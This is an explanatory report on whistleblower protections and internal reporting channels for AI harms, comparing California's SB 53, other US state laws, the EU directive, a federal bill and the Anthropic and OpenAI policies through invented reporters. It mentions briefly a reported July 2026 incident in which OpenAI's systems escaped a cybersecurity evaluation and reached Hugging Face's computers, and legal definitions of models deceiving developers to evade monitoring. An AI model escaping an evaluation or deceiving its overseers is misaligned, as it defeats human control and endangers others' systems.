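# Whistleblowing channels for harms from AI systems: anonymity, retaliation protection and response deadlines

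## What a whistleblowing channel does and why AI harms are hard to report

A whistleblowing channel is a way to receive, investigate and answer reports from people with inside knowledge of wrongdoing or danger. It can be a telephone line, a web form, a compliance officer or an office in a government agency. These channels usually handle reports of fraud, bribery, harassment and breaches of safety rules. People who build, test or use AI systems may instead need to warn about what a system can do or the errors it makes, and the channels and the laws behind them are often poorly suited to such warnings.

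Insiders are worth listening to because of what they find. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites figures from Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) showing that in other industries whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits uncover 16.5%. Fraud leaves a trail in the accounts, so these figures are at best a rough guide to technical dangers.

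### The stages of a report

*Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a voluntary guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides the recipient's work into four steps: receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. For the person who reports, the process begins before the report is received and may continue after the recipient closes the case.

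A company is about to release a new AI model. An engineer on its testing team tries 200 times to get the model to help attack a water plant's control software, and it gives working help 14 times. Her manager files the result. The safety report the company then publishes covers only an earlier round of tests, in which the model refused every time.

The engineer first has to judge whether her suspicion is good enough to report. Many whistleblower laws require a reasonable belief, meaning that a person with her knowledge could sensibly have believed the report, even if it proves wrong. Others require only good faith, which means that she sincerely believed it. With the test log in front of her, she meets both standards. A salesman who took a rumour about "hidden tests" for fact might have good faith but lack a reasonable belief.

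Then she has to decide whether to speak at all. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. At least two-thirds first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. At least 43% feared retaliation, at least 40% doubted that anyone would act, and at least 47% worried about the social consequences. The sample includes only people who spoke up and whose cases became well known, so it cannot show how often the same fears keep people quiet.

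She can report through an internal channel, which the organisation runs or pays someone else to run, or through an external channel, which a regulator, prosecutor or other public authority runs. She can also go to the press or the public, which the European Union's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), calls public disclosure. The directive encourages people to report internally first if the organisation can deal with the problem and they see no risk of retaliation, but it lets them go straight to an authority.

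Whistleblowers tend to report inside their organisation first and to outsiders later. In Beri and Baker's study, half made their first report internally, and at least 83% made their last one to an outside party. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, expects the same pattern there. In *Call on AI Companies* (2025), it argues that research and engineering depend on discussion, so staff will usually raise a concern with colleagues and managers first.

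Suppose the engineer writes to her company's ethics line. She can sign the report openly, report confidentially, or report anonymously. The recipient of a confidential report knows who she is but must not reveal it, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who she is. Anonymity protects her even if the recipient is careless, but it makes follow-up questions harder. If only five people saw the test log, the contents of the report still narrow the search to those five.

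Next the recipient sorts the report by how likely and how severe the harm is, and assigns it to someone. ISO calls this triage, and advises organisations to also assess the risk of retaliation against the reporter at this stage. A technical warning can easily go no further, because a lawyer who does not know whether 14 successes in 200 attempts is a lot may mistake the problem for an ordinary product defect.

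If the report passes triage, an investigation follows. The company may investigate the report itself or pay an outside firm to do it, and sometimes an outside body imposes an inquiry. An investigator who finds the report wholly or partly correct has substantiated it, and the substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that are substantiated. A substantiated report leads to change only if someone takes corrective action, which means changing a system, a practice or a person's position because of the report. In the engineer's case, the company might publish the missing tests, strengthen the model's safeguards before release or move the manager. It also owes the engineer feedback, which the European Union defines as information about the action that the recipient of the report has taken or plans to take, and the grounds for it.

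If she gets no answer, or an unconvincing one, she may report the problem outside the organization. At any stage, her employer may retaliate against her for reporting by dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise harming her. Whether a court will help her depends on whether she made a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets the law's conditions on its subject matter, who receives it and what the reporter believes. Warnings about AI often don't meet the condition on subject matter.

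### Why AI dangers fit the channels badly

The engineer may be unable to name a law that her company has broken. This matters in the United States because most protection for private-sector staff covers reports of unlawful conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives an example: a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may well create a risk without violating any law.

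*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a case close to the engineer's. A company's own evaluation reveals that users can get a new model to plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds flimsy safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold write that a resourceful prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but beforehand the illegality is highly uncertain, as is the legal position of an employee fired for telling a government agency. The paper dates from June 2025, before California passed its law on frontier AI, so the answer in California may now differ for the largest developers. Bullock and Arnold also argue more broadly that law lags behind technology. When the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, nobody could say for sure whether it was legal, and by the time the courts had decided, new services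 with slightly different designs had raised the question again.

The gap has exceptions. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists statutes that protect warnings of danger even when no law has been broken: one for US federal employees, one for railway workers and one in Illinois. Ganz and Koch add New York's. The European Union's directive goes part of the way. It protects reports of conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of a rule in the areas the directive covers. This includes some clever evasions, but it helps little where no rule exists. ISO's guideline goes furthest and counts any act or omission that can cause harm as wrongdoing, including risks to public health and safety. A company that follows it would have to take the engineer's report seriously, but she could not enforce the guideline in court.

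A law that protected any report that a company had broken its own safety policy would expose the company with the strictest policy to the most complaints and would not affect a company with no policy. LawAI observes that the existing danger statutes avoid this problem because their protection depends on how serious and how likely the risk is. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee give trade secrets to a competitor and present it as a warning. They therefore favour protecting reports made inside the company or to government about dangers that are "substantial and specific", and they concede that this would probably exclude highly speculative fears.

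AI risks are often matters of probability, which makes them harder to demonstrate than a forged invoice. The engineer has a rate of 7% under test conditions, but its real-world significance depends on how many people will try, how good the other safeguards are and whether an attacker could have managed without the model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that a reporter may struggle to show a substantial and specific danger because the nature and timing of the risks are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them. It discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would lower the probability of a catastrophe.

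In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) are less worried about the wording, because courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. But they consider it unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw a July 2026 incident and warned a government body beforehand. In that incident, OpenAI's systems broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

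Outsiders also struggle to notice what insiders don't report. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on how much they publish. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures taken against them and 15% for the effects of models in use. An agency that receives a report may have nothing to compare it with, and Ganz and Koch warn that it may have no staff able to evaluate it.

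Some of the people who see the evidence are not employees. Developers bring in contractors and outside evaluators to attack their models before release, and independent researchers, some of them volunteers, probe the models afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues treat whether whistleblower protections should cover these people as a central open question. Wider coverage would strengthen accountability, but developers would have to pay for extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. Companies' terms of service also often forbid independent safety testing, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection. The European Union's directive covers the self-employed, volunteers and the staff of contractors and suppliers, provided that what they report counts as a breach.

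Even an employed tester may lack protection when she reports a danger, because finding dangers is her job. Ganz and Koch point out that protection for "duty speech", meaning warnings given as part of one's ordinary work, varies from state to state, and that an employer can argue that a safety researcher who reported a flaw was only doing what she was paid for.

The difficulties are different at a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system. In a second invented case, a health insurer buys a system that recommends which claims to refuse. After an update, a nurse who handles appeals notices that it keeps recommending refusal of rehabilitation for stroke patients whose hospital used an older form of record. Her department reverses most of these refusals when patients complain, but most patients do not. Each refusal on its own looks like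 an ordinary mistake, and only someone who reads dozens of them can see the pattern. The nurse knows the patients but has never seen the model, while the vendor's engineers who understand the model never see a patient. She cannot tell whether the insurer has broken insurance law, discrimination law or no law, and her concern does not fit easily into a reporting form whose categories are fraud, harassment and conflict of interest.

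Her case also falls well short of the catastrophic harm that much of the new AI legislation targets. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg object that a catastrophe threshold leaves out harms such as biased hiring software and damage to children's mental health.

### The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024

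On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies drew public attention to the gap between what is dangerous and what is illegal by publishing an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, and of these only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was a current employee of either company. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

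The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" appeared a few weeks after news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to accept sweeping non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the employer, or lose their vested equity. The signatories made a broader argument that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. They wrote that the companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, the signatories argued, but confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the company that may be at fault. They said ordinary whistleblower protections did not help "because they focus on illegal activity", and many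 of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

They asked AI companies to commit themselves to four things:

1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, including in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets;
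4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

In their fourth request, the signatories conceded that people should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public.

OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" at the time, according to The Decoder, and had recently formed a safety committee that included its chief executive, Sam Altman. A company hotline covers at most one of the three recipients named in the second request, since the other two were regulators and an independent body.

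Legislators took up part of what the signatories had asked of companies. Bullock and Arnold credit the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers with helping to persuade lawmakers that existing law had gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks. A federal bill that would reach further was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

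The fourth request, protection for disclosure to the public, has had the least success. Even Ganz and Koch, who argue for broad protection almost everywhere else, advise American legislators against it because they consider it unprecedented in the United States.

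## Who may report, and which AI harms count

A whistleblower law protects people only if it covers both their position (its personal scope) and what they have to report (its material scope). It may therefore fail to protect a contractor who has proof of a crime, because it doesn't cover contractors, or an employee who has found a lethal danger, because the danger is legal.

Four invented people will help to compare the laws. The first is the safety engineer whose test log records 14 occasions on which a new model helped with an attack on a water plant. She works in California for a large AI developer. The second is a product engineer at the same company who builds the model's phone app. A colleague has shown him the log. The third is a self-employed red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The developer pays her by the month, and she produced several of the 14 cases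 in the log. The fourth is a ward nurse whose hospital bought an AI system that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Since its latest update, the system has missed sepsis in patients on dialysis.

### The employees whom SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, added sections 1107 and 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code. They apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

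It is unclear which companies these are. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the same month, also names Google and Anthropic among the companies that Californian and European rules govern. An employee may therefore have to find out how much computing power her employer has used to know whether the law applies to her.

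Inside such a company, only a "covered employee" has the special protection for warnings of danger. The law defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and death, injury or loss of property follows;
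- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody yet knows how many employees this definition covers, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. On a broad reading, it covers anyone who works on information security, since they count as responsible for the risk of stolen weights. On a narrow reading, it covers only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. The safety engineer should qualify under either reading, but the product engineer who read the same log almost certainly does not.

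Section 1107.1 does not protect people who are not employees. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have protected contractors, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, but the version that passed does not. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that it also excludes consultants and external auditors. LawAI sees one merit in limiting protection to a small group, because the people best able to judge a risk should make better reports. That may justify excluding product engineers, but not red-teamers, whose job is to find such risks. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but someone who tests for three developers in a year is less likely to succeed.

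### How large a danger, and of what kind

SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* reproduces, is what makes this narrow. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's model creates a foreseeable and material risk that meets all of these conditions:

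1. the model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage;
2. the harm would come from a single incident;
3. in that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

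The safety engineer can probably meet the condition on the number of people harmed, since contaminated drinking water could injure thousands in one incident, but the condition on the kind of conduct is a problem. In her tests, the model helps a person who would then carry out the attack, and LawAI reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. Her warning would have qualified if the model had helped with a nerve agent or had attacked the plant by itself. LawAI gave a similar example when SB 53 was still a draft, and it also applies to the final law. A model that gives extremely effective guidance on conventional explosives falls outside the list of covered conduct, even if terrorists could use it to kill hundreds of people.

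The required number of victims is a further obstacle. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and observes that the wording implies a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report to the government. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate events could also fall below the threshold, because no single incident would kill more than 50. The same could apply to chatbots that reinforce their users' delusions, a harm Legal 500 mentions, because they harm people one at a time.

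Lawmakers also excluded some risks, including those from information that a model provides but anyone could already find, and those from lawful activity by the federal government. Luskin objects to the exclusion for federal activity, arguing that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful but still did lasting harm to people's health.

Luskin argues that a whistleblower would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material. The text requires only reasonable cause to believe this. But the belief must cover the number of victims, the kind of conduct, and whether the harm would come from a single incident, and LawAI fears that this requirement alone will keep people from reporting. An employee who foresaw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have met the conduct requirement, because the break-in was an autonomous cyberattack, but would still have needed grounds to expect more than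 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

A member of the security team may be a covered employee under SB 53 because she manages the risk that someone will steal the model's weights. But LawAI notes that the law does not protect warnings about the risk of a critical safety incident as such, even inside the company. Her warning about theft is therefore protected only if she can connect the theft to a catastrophe or a breach of the law.

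### Reports that a company has broken the law

Employees who warn of harms short of a catastrophe can often rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule. They may report the violation to a government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. Kodama and Chen quote the law as applying "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so an employer cannot defeat a safety engineer's claim by arguing that finding dangers is her job.

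SB 53 made section 1102.5 much more useful to AI staff because it turned several voluntary promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and publish a report on each new model before deploying it. Any employee with reasonable cause to think that the company has failed in one of these duties can report the failure as a violation of law. This closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described, at least for the largest developers in California and the policies in their published frameworks.

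Section 1102.5 is the safety engineer's better route. If her company's framework promises to test whether models help with cyberattacks and to act on the results, then releasing the model despite the results breaches the framework and therefore the law. The misleading safety report may be another violation, though the company could reply that the ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk, and that helping with a human's cyberattack does not meet the definition. The product engineer can make the same report on the same terms. The nurse can also use section 1102.5, but she must find a rule other than SB 53 that her hospital has broken, because the hospital trains no models. As a contractor, the red-teamer can use neither section.

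On reports of violations, at least, the text of SB 53 that FindLaw reproduces is fairly plain about employees outside the covered group: it preserves the right of "employees who are not covered employees" to report breaches of the act under section 1102.5. Luskin nevertheless considers it unclear what the act does for these employees, and reads the text as a virtual admission that it leaves many of them out. Luskin's doubts about who may receive reports are harder to dismiss. Covered employees may go to "the Attorney General" or "a federal authority" about a danger, but the text does not specify whether the attorney general is California's or the country's, or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. LawAI takes the attorney general to be California's, as do Kodama and Chen.

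California's courts also allow employees to sue over dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin thinks this gives AI staff significant rights without SB 53's burdens. LawAI is more cautious about such judge-made protection in general, because even a lawyer often cannot predict whether a court will apply it to particular facts. That makes it more useful to someone who has already lost their job than to someone deciding whether to speak up.

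### Good faith and reasonable cause

As LawAI has pointed out, SB 53 sets a lower standard for using a company's reporting channel than for protection against retaliation. A covered employee may use a large developer's anonymous internal channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. But she has a retaliation claim under section 1107.1 only if she had "reasonable cause" for that belief.

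Suppose a covered employee on the security team hears at lunch that a model has copied its own weights to an outside server. He believes it and files an anonymous report without checking the access logs, which he could have read in ten minutes. The copy turns out to be a routine backup. His manager recognises his phrasing and moves him off the team. He was entitled to use the channel, but anonymity was his only protection until he was identified. He may well have no claim under section 1107.1, because a reasonable person with his access would have checked the logs.

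One argument for a low standard at the start is that a company benefits from hearing half-formed worries early. But an employee who knows about the higher standard has good reason to wait until she has gathered evidence before reporting, and if she waits, the company loses that benefit.

### New York and Illinois

According to LawAI, Illinois's general whistleblower law protects any employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", so it avoids this mismatch for dangers to the public. The man on the security team would have a much stronger case in Illinois.

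New York's general law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who warn of significant harm to even one person, even if no one has broken a law. All four reporters would be in a stronger position in New York than in California, but LawAI notes that most people who work on frontier models are in California.

New York has also passed a law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. The state's general law already protects people who warn of danger, so RAISE probably matters to whistleblowers mainly because it adds legal duties whose breach they can report.

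### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's existing general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to Kodama and Chen, employees whose contracts fall under EU law can enforce the directive's protection from August 2026. That date reflects the Act as it stood in January, before the EU amended it in July 2026.

The directive covers more people than any of the American laws. It protects the self-employed, volunteers and the staff of contractors, so the red-teamer would have protection in Europe whether she worked for herself or for a testing firm. It also protects the reporter's family. SB 53 does not, which LawAI regards as a weakness because couples around San Francisco often both work in the AI industry, and the fear that an employer will punish a spouse can keep someone from reporting.

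The directive still requires a breach, but the AI Act adds rules whose breach people can report. According to Kodama and Chen, the Act's safety requirements for the most powerful models apply to companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. This computing threshold is a tenth of California's.

Companies can show that they meet these requirements by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined to sign the Code. Signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if the person obtained it through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. This wording covers the red-teamer. Signatories must assess risks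 from offensive cyber capabilities in general, whereas California's SB 53 lists only autonomous cyberattacks, so the safety engineer's test log fits the Code better. However, the European Commission enforces the Code, and it is doubtful that a dismissed contractor could sue under it herself.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced on 15 May 2025 with five senators from both parties. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

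Grassley's bill has no casualty threshold and no list of qualifying jobs. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors of practically any business, so it would apply to a hospital as well as to OpenAI. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with authority to act. Their reports could concern:

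- a lapse in security that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI;
- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The text protects reports of conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be a violation or a security lapse. This is a stricter standard than good faith alone, which Luskin writes is all a reporter would need.

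Most of the criticism concerns the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The law that protects federal employees covers disclosure of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how anyone responded to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill but want to amend it, call the phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law in their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A reporter would have to show both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate, and the bill does not define an appropriate response. An employer could cite any measure it had taken, however cosmetic, to argue that the reporter had no protection.

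The reporter would need only a reasonable belief on both points, so the double burden is lighter than it seems. The safety engineer could meet that standard once her manager had filed her result and the company had released the model anyway. An earlier report would be riskier, because when she first sees the 14 successes and tells her manager, nobody has yet failed to respond. The bill, read literally, might not protect that first warning, which is the one most likely to prevent harm.

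Gitau and colleagues allow that the phrase may have been a harmless drafting choice, but they want Congress to delete it. The sponsors' own announcement, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), also describes protection for people who disclose "failures to respond to substantial dangers". In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues nevertheless presented the bill as protecting disclosure of the danger itself, and called that its defining feature. If specialists who have studied the text can summarise it this way, an engineer at an AI company could easily assume she has more protection than she does.

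The bill also leaves out violations of state law. A researcher who told a federal agency that her company had breached SB 53 would get no federal protection unless she could also show that she reasonably believed she was reporting something on the federal list. Gitau and colleagues point out that states are legislating on AI faster than Congress, so this gap may grow.

### Outside evaluators

The bill would protect the red-teamer because the developer pays her directly. It would do much less for a researcher at an independent evaluation organisation, because such organisations sometimes test models through unpaid partnerships. The researcher might discover that the developer published only the favourable results, or designed the test so that it was bound to understate what the model can do.

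The bill prohibits retaliation by an employer, which it defines as someone who pays the covered individual for work. The researcher's employer is the evaluation organisation, so it could not punish her for reporting. But the developer whose conduct she reported could end the partnership or refuse to work with her, and Gitau and colleagues conclude that on a plain reading she would have no claim against the developer.

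The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud law Congress passed after Enron collapsed, offers a parallel. Its whistleblower section protected employees of publicly traded companies. The Department of Labor's narrow readings led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that it also protects the staff of a public company's contractors.

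Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence the person's work under a contract. This would protect evaluators whether or not the developer paid for the tests. It would not cover volunteers who probe a model after its release without an agreement.

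### The four reporters under each law

The table assumes that each person works where the law applies, has reasonable grounds for the report and makes it to a recipient the law recognises.

| Law | Safety engineer | Product engineer | Contracted red-teamer | Hospital nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (section 1107.1) | Yes for a breach of SB 53; probably not for the danger itself, because a human directs the attack | No, unless a court reads "covered employee" very broadly | No | No, because the hospital is not a frontier developer |
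| California's general law (section 1102.5) | Yes, for a violation of law | Yes, for a violation of law | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | Yes, if she can identify a rule that the hospital seems to have broken |
| New York's general law | Yes, even if the danger is legal | Yes, even if the danger is legal | Yes, even if the danger is legal | Yes, even if the danger is legal |
| EU directive with Article 87 | Yes, for a breach of the AI Act or another rule within the directive | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
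| Federal bill (not yet law) | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition, because the developer pays her directly | Probably yes, on the same condition |

The nurse is only "probably" covered by the federal bill because its definition of an artificial system excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. If the sepsis warning is one feature of a records program that thousands of hospitals use, her employer might claim this exception. She would have a good answer, because another part of the bill's definition of AI covers machine-learning techniques without that exception. Patient-safety laws may also protect her.

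The nurse has a stronger case about the danger than the safety engineer does. She can name the patients the system missed, which makes the danger very specific. The engineer has a success rate from a test and an estimate of what attackers might do.

### What Congress may change

The federal bill has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in its favour to the chair of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, which has jurisdiction over the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500 still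 described the bill as pending on 5 November.

If Congress does not pass the bill before a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the six senators who introduced the bill are Democrats, so the change of majority need not hurt it. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating what to include in the defence bill.

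Other federal proposals could displace some of the state rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which they later split into separate bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years and could be renewed. It would not affect state rules on how people use AI or general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office said the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act, the part that would replace those laws, was waiting for a committee hearing.

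If Congress displaced SB 53's duties on developers, California employees would have no breach of those duties to report under section 1102.5. Section 1102.5 itself would probably survive, as would the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois, because they govern employment in every industry and do not regulate how companies build models. Whether section 1107.1 would survive is harder to predict, because it is an employment rule that applies only to frontier developers. The Great American AI Act contained its own whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues say they met best practice only "to an extent".

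By December, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

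## How AI companies receive and investigate reports

Someone who reports a danger internally at an AI company depends on a channel that the company designed and staffs. OpenAI published its rules for handling such reports in October 2024, and Anthropic published part of its rules in December 2025, so outsiders can at least check what these two companies promise. Google, Meta and xAI had not published their rules by June 2026.

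### What an internal channel needs

The most detailed checklist for these channels is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a safety rating of nine AI developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Most of the checklist's 29 criteria come from ISO's guideline, the European directive and the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines, and the rest are specific to AI.

The safety engineer with 14 successful attacks in her log would need several things from her company's channel:

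- Several ways in. If she can report only to her manager, the man who filed her result away decides whether anyone else hears of it. A compliance office, a hotline that an outside firm runs and a named board member would each give her a way past him.
- A recipient who is not the subject of the report. An executive who approved the release cannot fairly judge whether the approval was sound.
- A route around senior executives. A compliance officer whose job depends on the chief executive is badly placed to investigate him, so a report about him should go to the directors.
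- Investigators who understand the technology and do not work for the department they are investigating.
- Records of what arrived, when it arrived and what the company decided. Without them, nobody may notice that three people in different teams have reported the same fault.
- Power to delay or change a release. An investigator who can only write a memo may finish it after the model has gone out.
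- A line to the board. Directors who never see any reports cannot tell whether the executives are dealing with them.

The institute's criteria cover everything on this list except power over a release. A channel for reporting fraud can work without that power because fraud reports usually concern something that has already happened, whereas the engineer's report concerns a model that the company is about to release.

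### What SB 53 requires of the channel

SB 53 requires a few of these features from large frontier developers. They must run an anonymous channel for covered employees and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it. The Future of Life Institute lists both duties in Illinois's SB 315 as well. Under SB 53, developers must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, though they need not share them with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

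*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2026) generously interprets this exception as requiring a separate process when a report accuses senior leaders. Under the exception, the company does not have to show the report to the accused person. But the exception does not specify who should investigate, and the other officers who read the report may be that person's closest colleagues.

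Quarterly updates to directors are also slow for a warning about a release. If the engineer reports a problem in the first week of a quarter and the company shares reports only in the last week, the directors could learn of it almost three months later. SB 53 allows the company to tell them sooner but does not require it. The act sets no standard for the investigators' technical skill and gives them no power over the release.

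### Anthropic's policy on noncompliance

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its published plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. An earlier version committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps carry out the plan, and to letting staff anonymously notify that officer of any noncompliance.

For some time Anthropic kept the rules for these reports private. When it announced the channel in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a commenter suggested a compromise, in which an outside auditor would read the rules and publish an opinion on them. In the survey answers printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic still described its policy as non-public. Then, in December 2025, it published the rules on noncompliance. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025)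 describes how they worked:

1. Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members. Research partners and organisations that evaluate its models also seemed able to use it, though AIWI wanted to clarify how far this went.
2. The reporter describes a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct and breaches of law fall under separate policies, which Anthropic has not published.
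3. The reporter can submit the report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting service.
4. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders.
5. If the report concerns that officer's own behaviour, it goes to Anthropic's president instead.

The default recipient is the weak point. The officer's job is to help the company follow its plan, so a report that it has not done so is often partly about his work. Before anyone has investigated, a reporter would have to decide whether she was accusing him, and she may not know who was at fault. The president, Daniela Amodei, is another founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. She sits on the board, so a report to her reaches a director, but not one who is independent of management.

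Anthropic stated in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey that its investigators can open an inquiry without management's approval, even into senior managers, and can hire outside experts. Some of the investigators are AI specialists. Anthropic also stated that staff can report to a board member or a board committee. The institute nevertheless gave the company no points for a separate route for reports about executives, for deadlines or for a right of appeal.

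### How Anthropic's policy changed in 2026

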